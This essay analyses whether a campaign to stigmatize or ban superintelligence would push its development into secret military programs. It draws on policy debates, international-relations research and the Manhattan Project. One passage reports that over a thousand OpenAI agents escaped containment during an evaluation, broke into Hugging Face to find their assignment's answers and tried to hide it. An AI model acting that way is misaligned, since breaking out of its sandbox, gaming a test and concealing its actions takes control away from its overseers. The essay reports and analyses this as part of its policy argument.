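# Would stigmatizing superintelligence drive its development into classified government programs?

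## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The displacement claim is that a taboo on superintelligence would lead private companies to stop developing it and military or intelligence agencies to take over the work in secret. The same technology would still be built, but the world would know less about it.

The argument is awkward for campaigners because someone can share all their beliefs about the danger, including that superintelligence could kill everyone, and still worry that shaming the companies would hand the technology to less accountable people. Most of the important terms have at least two current meanings, so judging the argument takes some care.

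### What the words mean

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it yet. The companies closest to building it are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models of their time.

Politicians have recently used "superintelligence" more broadly. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that all American government documents would use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether he had the existing concept in mind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are sponsoring an American ban, and their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range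 of tasks. A system that only matches humans is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's president has said that the company's model Astra might already qualify as AGI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, so the bill's definition may cover models that companies have already released.

Stigma is social condemnation that makes an activity shameful for the people who do it, fund it or defend it, whether or not it is illegal. A taboo is a stigma so widely shared that most actors rule the activity out without weighing its benefits, as food companies do with selling human meat.

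A ban is a law and stigma is social disapproval, and either can exist without the other. Double parking is illegal, but few people are ashamed of it, while many would be ashamed to work for a tobacco company, which is legal. Bans and stigma also affect different people. Legislators can write a national-security exemption into a ban so that it doesn't cover military or intelligence activity. They can't write such an exemption into stigma, but stigma only affects people who care what others think, which may or may not include military officers who control budgets.

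A classified program is government work whose content, and sometimes existence, may legally be known only to cleared people, meaning those the government has vetted and given access. A company can do such work under contract on its own premises, so development can move into a classified program while staying at the same site. The move limits who may see the work, which makes outside scrutiny harder. Outside scrutiny means examination by people who answer to neither the developer nor the agency running the program.

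Nationalization is government taking ownership of a company or its assets. It still happens in rich democracies. The UK Parliament, for example, passed a Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act in 2026. Soft nationalization is growing government control over companies that stay in private hands, through contracts, access rules, security requirements and legal threats. Neither is the same as secrecy, since a state-owned steelworks can be open to the public and a private contractor can build a classified spy satellite.

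### The campaign against superintelligence

The present campaign dates from 22 October 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on a very short public declaration organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, some through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

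The organizers wrote that they wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. This comes close to describing how stigma forms, because disapproval shames people only once everyone knows that everyone else disapproves too.

Still, the signatories disagree about how strong the statement is. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collected some of their comments for the institute. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Moore's comment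 expresses stigma in the full sense, while Russell's hardly does. The statement's two conditions also keep it short of a taboo, since someone waiting for scientific consensus is still weighing the matter.

The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, described the second figure as showing that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but this overstates the result, because someone can want both regulation and a race. None of the results Hardin gives separate development by companies from development by governments, which is the distinction that matters most for displacement.

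In July 2026 the campaign gained a vivid example. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". More than a thousand agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) had escaped containment during a safety exercise. They broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios, and tried to hide what they were doing.

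A thousand of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI was slow to notice. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put the delay at a week, while the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* put it at nearly two weeks. Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, later published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

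The incident both weakens and supports the displacement claim. A private developer lost control of its systems, so leaving the work with companies is not safe. But the public found out, and outsiders examined part of what happened, though on OpenAI's terms. If the same thing had happened inside a classified program, the law might have kept all of it secret.

Sanders had put the condemnation of superintelligence into draft legislation before the July breach. A March 2026 draft of his bill for a moratorium on new AI data centers contains the core sentence of the October statement (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). On 3 September he and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, citing the breach among their reasons, and on 23 September they unveiled the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as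 unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September proposing a similar ban. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, which adds that bills from individual members very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, but the government declined, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. In mid-November another MP, Ben Lake, was preparing to lead the first Commons debate on the subject, according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. The campaign has so far gathered a good deal of condemnation of superintelligence but has not secured a ban.

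### Companies or the technology

A campaign can stigmatize the firms that build superintelligence, or the act of building it, no matter who does it. These sound similar but could have opposite effects on governments.

If the public comes to believe that the trouble with superintelligence is greedy executives, a government laboratory looks like a remedy, because its staff earn no stock options, serve the nation, and answer to an elected president. A researcher embarrassed by her job at a frontier developer could move there and feel better about herself. Stigma of this kind could push work toward the state even if nobody intended it to.

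If people instead believe that no one can control superintelligence, they will see a general who builds it as just as reckless as a chief executive who does. The stigma would then apply to government work too, and an official who proposes a secret program has to worry that a leak would damage his reputation. Secrecy would weaken that pressure, since it's hard to shame people for work the public doesn't know about, but the people inside the program would still know what they were building.

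The actual campaign condemns both the companies and the technology. Sanders and Casar announced their bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", and Sanders said the future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". But their prohibition covers any "person or entity", and they also object that the machines are uncontrollable. Whether "entity" includes a federal agency is a major legal question. Sobel focuses more consistently on the technology. He told Parliament that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and compared it to a rogue power "under no one's command".

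Sobel has also written that the government must treat the threat as a national security priority. That language carries a different risk, because it gives security agencies a reason to take an interest. An agency that studies a dangerous technology to defend against it may end up wanting its own.

### The five links

For stigma to make things worse by displacement, five things have to be true:

1. Stigma shrinks private work on superintelligence.
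2. Governments still want the result.
3. People, chips and model weights can move to them.
4. The new program is classified.
5. The outcome is worse than the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the stigma.

Evidence that private work is shrinking would include resignations over the purpose of the work, good researchers turning down job offers, investors pulling out, and companies canceling projects. There is little such evidence so far. ABC News reported that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. One was a safety researcher at OpenAI, and another, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their endorsements show that some people inside the companies share the condemnation, but they had not left their jobs over it. OpenAI also released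 Astra on the same day that Sanders announced his ban.

Whether governments still want superintelligence is easier to observe, through budgets, orders, contracts and leaders' public statements. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and Walker quotes him promising to "encourage it, not rein it in". Because he habitually uses the word for all AI, this is strong evidence that he wants American AI to lead and weaker evidence that he wants a machine smarter than everyone. The British government's refusal to back Sobel's bill is weaker evidence still, since a minister can oppose a ban without wanting to build superintelligence. People in the security world also disagree with one another. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former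 national security adviser, both signed the October statement.

Moving superintelligence development into a classified government program would require moving model weights, chips and people. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They can be copied quickly, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Chips sit in data centers that somebody owns, so the relevant evidence is the government's own computing capacity and its legal power to take or rent more. People are the hardest to move because they need clearances, many are foreign citizens, and they can refuse.

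The stigma that drives researchers out of companies could also keep them out of government programs. A researcher who quits because she thinks superintelligence is immoral won't build it for the army, but one who quits because she is tired of being called an oligarch's helper might. Displacement is therefore most likely when the stigma is strong enough to hurt companies but doesn't extend to the government.

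Government programs aren't necessarily classified. NASA, for example, showed the first moon landing on live television. The evidence that bears on whether a superintelligence program would be classified is how governments have treated comparable technologies, what secrecy laws cover, and whether a military agency takes over. A move to a civilian government laboratory that published its results would not count as displacement in the sense used here.

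Judging whether classified government development would be worse means comparing how state and private programs have handled accidents, how fast they moved, how easily anyone could stop them, and how much outsiders learned. The comparison has to be with companies as they are, and a frontier developer that takes a week or more to notice a break-in by its own agents doesn't set a high standard.

### Why the baseline matters

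Governments might take over frontier AI for reasons unrelated to stigma, for example because it becomes too militarily useful to leave in private hands. If they would have done so anyway, stigma isn't the cause, and abandoning the campaign to stigmatize superintelligence wouldn't prevent it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a classified superintelligence program by 2035 is 60% without stigma and 65% with it. Stigma would then account for five of those 65 points, or about one such program in thirteen, so critics who blamed campaigners for a program that came to light would probably be wrong. Stigma could also affect timing, for example by bringing forward by two years a government takeover that would have happened anyway. A taboo that reached officials and legislators might instead cut the chance from 60% to 40%, in which case stigma would make a classified program less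 likely, contrary to the displacement claim.

Even if stigma displaces some work into classified programs, the campaign may not do harm overall, because other work may stop altogether. Suppose that without stigma a company is certain to build superintelligence. With stigma, there's a 50% chance that nobody builds it, a 20% chance that a company still does, and a 30% chance that a classified program does. If a company's program counts as one unit of harm, nobody building it as zero, and a classified program as *h*, the expected harm with stigma is 0.2 + 0.3*h*. That exceeds the one unit expected without stigma only if *h* is above about 2.7. So if the company's program carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, the classified program would have to carry a risk above about 53% for the campaign to have made things worse. The threshold would be lower for someone who expects great good from superintelligence,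 because they would count nobody building it as a loss.

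## Theoretical arguments for and against displacement

Well before anyone campaigned to prohibit superintelligence, critics argued that limits on AI would push the work out of sight. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote against a proposed pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The pause's supporters imagined a treaty binding every country that could build advanced AI, but she thought governments might really adopt a pause that bound only a few Western countries. In that case, she expected illegal laboratories to form inside the pausing countries and train their models on computers abroad. She also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to work for organizations elsewhere, often remotely. Some governments, she thought, might sign a treaty and continue development in secret.

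Only the prediction about governments describes displacement into classified programs, since the others concern criminals and foreign companies. But Belrose's point about researchers applies wherever the work goes. The people who obey a restriction are mostly the ones who take the danger seriously, so the people who continue the work are less careful than average.

### Ball's monopoly argument and Tegmark's replies

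When the Future of Life Institute published its statement in October 2025, Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that the prohibition it called for would leave superintelligence to government-approved institutions. The statement would lift the prohibition once scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. Ball thinks establishing that would require someone to build at least large parts of the system and study it under tight constraints. If the law forbids everyone else to try, only an institution with government approval could do so. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his objection that governments already have "militaries, police, and a monopoly on legitimate violence". Giving them sole control of superintelligence as well sounded to him like "the worst possible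 way" to build it.

The following month, Ball debated Tegmark, the institute's president, on a podcast that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said his nightmare was a tyranny in which a small group would control the decisive "tool of violence" without real democratic legitimacy, a middle class would live off its legal privileges, and a large underclass would have little power over its own life. He considered this worse than losing the AI race to China.

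Ball's argument only works if the prohibition is conditional, because a permanent ban needs no official laboratory to work out when to lift it. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, unless their bill opens development to the government in some other way. According to Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement and had assumed that the condition was added to win over people like Ball. Zvi doubts that Ball would have kept quiet.

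Ball's argument also implies centralization but not secrecy, since an official laboratory could publish its results. Some of the statement's supporters denied that a prohibition needs a central body. In the 1970s, biologists agreed among themselves to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments, without a treaty or a specially licensed laboratory. But they gave up much less than an AI company would, since nobody had yet built an industry on those experiments.

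Tegmark's main answer to Ball was that the law could work like drug approval. A company would give independent experts quantitative evidence that its system was safe enough, as the builder of a nuclear reactor has to calculate the risk of a meltdown. Private companies would keep developing AI and compete to meet the standard first, so no official monopoly would arise. This avoids the problem Ball raised, but mostly by replacing the ban with a licensing system. Ball complained at the end that Tegmark had hardly defended the actual statement. He also thought licensing would itself make tyranny more likely.

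Tegmark also compared superintelligence to hydrogen bombs. He pointed out that the law doesn't let Ball buy one or let Tegmark start plutonium research in his MIT lab. I think the comparison helps Ball's argument more than Tegmark's, because the governments that keep hydrogen bombs out of private hands have built thousands of their own in highly classified programs.

Tegmark also gave a better reply, that security officials have their own reasons to fear superintelligence. He said that Mullen, the former Joint Chiefs chairman, signed the statement largely because he saw loss of control as a national security threat, whether a foreign power or a machine overthrew the American government. Tegmark expects the Chinese Communist Party to reason the same way, since it won't tolerate a technology that might replace it. If he's right, governments would decline to build superintelligence for the same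 reason they'd stop companies from building it. But officials would have to believe that they couldn't control it either, and they could easily conclude instead that the problem was careless companies.

### Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) has the most complete list of the ways a pause could send AI into secret programs. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argues that people alive today would often do well to accept a substantial risk from superintelligence, because it might cure the diseases and aging that will otherwise kill them. Near the end of the paper, he lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

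Several possible effects of a pause amount to displacement or something close to it. Work may continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. A pause with a national-security exemption may shift AI development from the civilian sector to the military. Bostrom expects this to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power, and "perhaps less competent alignment efforts" (work on making AI do what people intend). An international agreement may tempt its members to cheat through covert programs. The push for a pause may also draw attention to the technology's strategic importance, which would make governments compete harder.

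Bostrom argues that a national moratorium that exempts security agencies makes militarization more likely, while a worldwide prohibition on new frontier systems might avoid this if it were effectively verified. However, he worries that a worldwide prohibition would become permanent and that its enforcement system could turn totalitarian. Without tight enforcement, development would continue in states that refused to join and in the secret programs of states that cheated.

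When he discusses stigma, however, he says a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that "stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence" than if it comes from technocrats. His fear that stigma would be too effective is hard to reconcile with the displacement claim that stigma fails because the work continues elsewhere. Both could come true only if civilians gave up superintelligence for good while the military, or some other country, kept developing it.

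Supporters of a pause have replied that most of the possibilities Bostrom lists describe a failed pause. Nobody is campaigning for a moratorium that exempts the military, so it seems unfair to hold that exemption against them. I think this is only a partial defense, because campaigners should be judged by what their campaign is likely to produce, and legislators often write weaker laws than campaigners wanted. But the reply does show that Bostrom lists possibilities without saying how likely any of them is. He calls them "quite plausible" and describes his own sketch of policy options as "the merest schematics".

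Ball returned to the subject in June 2026, shortly before joining OpenAI, in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He warned that "government monopolization of frontier AI" could have very frightening results for civil liberties. This time he attributed the risk to a Trump administration program, not to stigma. The program was a voluntary one for testing models before release. Its details were mostly classified and intelligence agencies ran it, so Ball feared that the public would stop knowing what the most advanced models could do. Because the administration was enthusiastic about AI, his warning is some evidence that governments move toward secrecy even without pressure from campaigners. Any estimate of stigma's effect should therefore include that tendency in its baseline.

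### What research on norms and secrecy adds

None of these writers explains why a government would hide a program instead of defending it. Scholars of international relations have studied the similar problem of what states do when they want something forbidden by rules they have endorsed.

Michael Poznansky examined the overthrow of foreign governments in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020). Early in the twentieth century, the United States openly sent marines into Caribbean countries. After 1945, when it had signed the United Nations Charter and other agreements against such intervention, it often used covert action instead. Poznansky argues that leaders hid operations they could not legally justify, because an open violation would have exposed them as hypocrites and made their other commitments less credible. They acted openly when they could find a justification. In 1961 the United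 States tried to overthrow Fidel Castro with a force of Cuban exiles and denied its involvement. In 1983 it openly invaded Grenada, citing a request from neighboring states and the safety of American citizens there.

This partly supports the displacement claim, because the rule against intervention changed how states intervened without stopping them. But it also implies that a hidden program is a substitute for a national-security exemption. A government with a legal exemption has no need to deny that its program exists, though it will probably classify the details for ordinary military reasons. A government that has accepted a ban without an exemption must either comply or conceal the whole program. So campaigners who closed the exemption would stop some government work, but they would also give governments that continued a stronger reason to hide it.

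Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) argues that rival governments often know more about each other than they tell the public. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots during the Korean War. American intelligence knew, but Washington kept quiet because public anger might have forced both sides into a larger war. If Carson's theory carries over to AI, an American agency that discovered a Chinese superintelligence program might not announce it, and China might also stay quiet about an American one. Both governments could then know about programs that were hidden from their citizens. This would weaken outside scrutiny, but it could also spare the governments some public pressure to race.

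*Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014), by Rebecca Adler-Nissen, describes three ways that states responded to condemnation by other states. Germany accepted the judgment after the Second World War and tried to change. When other European Union members imposed diplomatic sanctions on Austria in 2000 because a far-right party had entered its government, Austria denied that it deserved the stigma. Cuba turned American condemnation into a source of pride.

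Stigma would lead a government to hide a superintelligence program only if the government were ashamed enough to conceal it but not ashamed enough to stop it. A government could instead give up superintelligence, claim that its own system is a defensive tool and so doesn't count, or boast about it, and none of these responses requires secrecy. Trump promised the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, which sounds much more like pride than shame. A government with that attitude might still classify its work to keep it from China, but stigma wouldn't be the reason.

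### Four mechanisms

From these arguments one can derive four separate ways in which stigma might increase the share of superintelligence work that happens in classified programs.

**Exemption.** Stigma creates support for a ban, but the ban's sponsors need votes from colleagues who worry about China, so they exempt military and intelligence work. Anyone who still wants to build superintelligence legally must then do it for the government. This is the simplest mechanism and probably the most likely one, given how often security agencies ask for exemptions. However, it requires the stigma to become law, and an exemption would allow a government program without funding it.

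**Concealment.** A government may join a ban on superintelligence and secretly break it, for the same reason that players cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries would both rather have no superintelligence than a race, but each would most like to be the only one that has it and least like to be the only one without it. Each then does better by cheating, whether or not the other complies, so both cheat and end up in the race they wanted to avoid. The dilemma disappears if both governments think superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, because then neither wants to be the only builder. Tegmark calls the contest to build it a "suicide race" for this reason. Whether a taboo leads to concealment or restraint thus depends a great deal on whether it changes officials' beliefs about control, or only what they're willing to say in public.

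**Transfer of staff and assets.** If stigma drives away a company's customers, investors and suppliers, a government that wants its staff and data centers can acquire them more cheaply. The company may also seek customers that don't mind the stigma, such as a defense ministry. Belrose's point about selection makes this worse, because the researchers most willing to follow the work into a secret program may be those least troubled by the danger. Ball concedes in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that the American government could in principle commandeer computing power under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. He doesn't expect it to, because the government and the companies depend on each other, and because banks, universities and other organizations that use AI would have a stake in preventing it. If stigma persuaded those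 organizations to stop using frontier AI, they would have less reason to object.

**Loss of private rivals.** The government's share of the work can grow even if no researchers or chips move into government programs. If two companies and one agency are working on superintelligence and the companies stop, the agency has a monopoly. The public also loses the companies' products, which were its best clue to what the agency might have.

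Companies may be quite vulnerable to a stigma that frightens away customers. Willison (2026) quotes a June comment by Ball that developers recover much of a model's enormous cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. Ball added that no one builds $100 billion data centers to serve a hundred or so government-approved companies. He was complaining about government restrictions, but losing customers to stigma would reduce the same income. The loss of private rivals could produce the monopoly that Ball fears, although it isn't strictly displacement, because no development has moved into government programs.

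### Why a taboo might bind governments too

The opposing theory starts from the fact that governments consist of people. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has argued since 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than formal regulation. He imagines AI researchers losing friends, spouses and landlords. Investors would pull out, and the banks, law firms and cloud providers that serve AI companies would follow because people treat evil as contagious. He argues that AI researchers might leave quickly because they are used to prestige, unlike researchers in fields that already attract hostility, who tend to have thick skins.

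Miller's argument about enforcement bears most directly on displacement. A ban on superintelligence would eventually depend on police officers and soldiers willing to use force against developers with a great deal to gain by resisting. Miller doesn't think they would do this for a rule they saw as mere paperwork, so they would have to believe that building superintelligence is wrong. A ban without stigma is therefore likely to be weak, and an effective ban would mean that many of the state's own agents shared the taboo.

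If officials and engineers share the stigma that makes a ban enforceable, it also makes a secret program hard to run. An officer who thinks building superintelligence is evil will be reluctant to command a project to build it, and may leak the project's existence. The agency would have to recruit engineers from universities where the work was considered shameful, without telling them much about it beforehand. Deliberate concealment by a government is most plausible where officials endorse the taboo in public but don't believe in it.

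The weakness in this theory is that people often excuse soldiers from rules they apply to everyone else. Almost every society condemns killing, and most honor those who kill in their wars. The public can exempt the military by custom, and reasons like "we have to build it before China does" have persuaded people before. A taboo on using something may also leave the people who build it feeling respectable. Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for Miller, who credits stigma with helping to prevent their spread and use, because weapons laboratories still manage to hire physicists.

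Critics of Miller's strategy say that calling developers evil before most people agree makes the accuser look bad too and makes the movement less credible. A campaign that only partly succeeded might also embarrass a few careful researchers into leaving while the companies carried on and security agencies took no notice.

Secrecy makes a program harder to run whether or not anyone feels shame. Requiring clearances shrinks the pool of talent, and researchers who are cleared can't publish or talk freely with colleagues elsewhere. Hiding a program's existence is harder than hiding its contents, because someone has to explain the money, the electricity and the missing staff. In the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, President Kennedy moved the landing to a quieter beach and canceled a second round of air strikes so that he could keep denying American involvement.

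In the interview, Ball describes society as an information processing system in which many people work on a problem in parallel, and he warns that secrecy leads to bad decisions because it throws most of that capacity away. He says that about 20 people were designing the administration's approach to AI governance, and that 15 of them didn't know much about AI. If he is right about secrecy, a secret program could also be slow and might never build superintelligence. If it did, its isolation would make its mistakes harder to catch.

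Finally, the American government gets its most advanced AI from private companies. If stigma shut those companies down, agencies would lose their suppliers and would have to take over what was left quickly or fall behind. Displacement is easier if the companies survive long enough to hand over working systems, which again suggests that moderate stigma is more dangerous than strong stigma.

### An illustrative calculation

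A second calculation, again with invented numbers, includes the classified programs that would have happened without stigma. Suppose that without stigma there's a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence and, if someone does, a 30% chance that it happens in a classified program. The chance of a classified build is then 27% (0.9 × 0.3), and the chance of an open build, by a company under outside scrutiny, is 63%. Suppose that stigma cuts the chance of anyone building it to 60% but doubles the classified share to 60%. The chance of a classified build rises to 36%, and the chance of an open build falls to 24%.

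If an open build again counts as one unit of harm and a classified build as *h*, total risk is 0.63 + 0.27*h* without stigma and 0.24 + 0.36*h* with it. Stigma lowers the risk from open building by 0.39 and raises the risk from classified building by 0.09*h*, so it raises total risk only if a classified build is more than about 4.3 times as dangerous as an open one.

Whether 4.3 is a lot depends on how dangerous a company's superintelligence would be. If it had more than about a 23% chance of causing a catastrophe, the government's couldn't be 4.3 times as likely to cause one, because that chance would exceed 100%. So on these numbers, someone who thinks companies are very likely to cause a catastrophe can't also think displacement makes the campaign a mistake. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if nothing like drug approval exists for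 AI, while Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. For Ball, even a small added risk of tyranny from a government monopoly would be many times worse than that.

The result changes quickly if stigma barely lowers the chance that anyone builds superintelligence. The table keeps the same starting point and assumes throughout that stigma raises the classified share to 60%.

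| Chance that anyone builds it, with stigma | Open build | Classified build | Stigma raises total risk if a classified build is more dangerous by a factor above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 14.3 |
| 45% | 0.18 | 0.27 | no factor is high enough |

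In the top row, stigma only moves the work into classified programs, so it does harm if those programs are even slightly more dangerous. In the bottom row, the classified share doubles, but a classified build is no more likely than before because building is much less likely overall. Critics who show that stigma would raise the government's share of the work therefore still need to show that it would make a government superintelligence more likely. If stigma cut the chance of building to 60% and raised the classified share only to 45%, the chance of a classified build would stay at 27%.

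Belrose's point about selection has the opposite effect. If the careful people leave the companies first, and the remaining companies are twice as dangerous as they would have been, then total risk with stigma at a 60% chance of building becomes 0.48 + 0.36*h*. The threshold falls from 4.3 to about 1.7, which is much easier to meet and doesn't require weaker stigma.

All of this assumes that going without superintelligence has no downside, which Bostrom would reject. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, provided that it doesn't kill them. Building it immediately therefore lengthens the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. If we use those figures in the example and assume that classified and open builds are equally dangerous, cutting the chance of building from 90% to 60%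 shortens expected lives at any risk below about 97%. Someone who accepts his model therefore has a reason to oppose the campaign even if no work ever becomes classified.

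## The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Invented numbers can illustrate when displacement would do harm, but judging how readily a government takes over a technology and hides it requires historical cases. The most famous is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI admire its speed, while critics of a ban on superintelligence worry about its secrecy. The project grew out of ordinary university physics, so its history may show why the government took over the work.

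### From open physics to an Army project

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. This process, soon called fission, releases a great deal of energy. The news spread openly, and Niels Bohr reported the result to a physics conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy. Physicists soon learned that each split nucleus also releases neutrons that can split others, which raised the possibility of a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Through 1939 and 1940 most American work on fission took place in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it.

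Physicists were the first to want secrecy. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their papers so that Germany couldn't use them. His first attempt failed, partly because he couldn't reach an agreement with the leading French team. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, reports that an American admiral told the scientists in April 1940 that they could censor themselves if they liked, but that the government would do nothing. That June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. Journals agreed to print the sensitive ones later with their original dates, so that authors would keep the credit. The Berkeley team that discovered plutonium submitted two letters to a journal, and the details stayed unpublished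 until after the war (*Inference*, 2021).

One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They might have gone much further if they had read the American result.

Nobody had shamed these physicists for studying fission. Their profession did condemn secrecy, until fear of Hitler overcame that norm. According to Physics Today (1976), scientists in Britain found the idea of secrecy "entirely alien" when Szilard raised it there in the 1930s, and even those who worried most about the consequences of their discoveries traditionally found it abhorrent.

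Civilians also built the organization that took over the work. In October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him about German research, President Roosevelt created a committee on uranium, whose first grant was $6,000. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, who ran the Carnegie Institution, persuaded Roosevelt to set up a National Defense Research Committee. It took over the uranium committee, removed its military members and blocked further publication of uranium research. The turning point came in July 1941, when a British committee reported that about ten kilograms of purified uranium would make a bomb and that one could be ready in roughly two years. The earlier American reviews Bush had received were less definite.

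Roosevelt approved the effort in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, in a note to Bush that ended "I think you had best keep this in your own safe". In June he assigned construction to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps knew how to build factories, and Bush's circle thought one of the armed services was needed for security. Leslie Groves, the officer who had built the Pentagon, took command in September.

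The Manhattan Project is strong evidence for one step in the displacement argument, that governments will want a decisive technology, and it shows that they may classify it. It is not evidence that stigma moves work into classified programs. Roosevelt's government took over a promising field because it feared a rival, though no campaigner had made the field disreputable. American officials could do the same, with or without stigma, if they came to believe that China was close to superintelligence.

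### How well the secret held

The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Gosling compares its plants, payroll and workforce with those of the American automobile industry. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on whether governments might attempt something similar with AI, estimates that spending peaked at about 0.4% of the American economy, equivalent to about $80 billion a year when the paper was written.

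Most of those 130,000 people didn't know what they were making. Under a rule called compartmentalization, each worker learned only what the job required. Bush's civilians introduced the rule to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. Groves, who is famous for it, enforced it more strictly. His staff split blueprints among different people and spread orders for materials over many suppliers so that nobody could guess the purpose. Many workers learned what they had been making from the radio, after the bombing of Hiroshima.

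Congress knew little more. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that seven or eight lawmakers knew about the bomb, and describes how congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million for it. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote in a memo that the money came from the Corps of Engineers' budget and a fund for "Expediting Production". Members of one House subcommittee had heard about the project in closed sessions, but only "in a general way". Patterson added that other members had heard a good deal from their constituents, which is unsurprising because the project employed so many people. A congressman could know about a huge plant in Tennessee without knowing what it produced. Harry Truman received his full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

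In 1950 the secretary of the Air Force asked Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's deputy, whether an organization like the Manhattan Project could develop guided missiles. Nichols thought not, because it would need a degree of secrecy "essential to avoid interference", and "You can only do it in time of war". Gosling agrees that secrecy let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for normal politics. Critics of displacement fear much the same thing, that secrecy officials justify by pointing to a foreign enemy also frees them from their own legislature.

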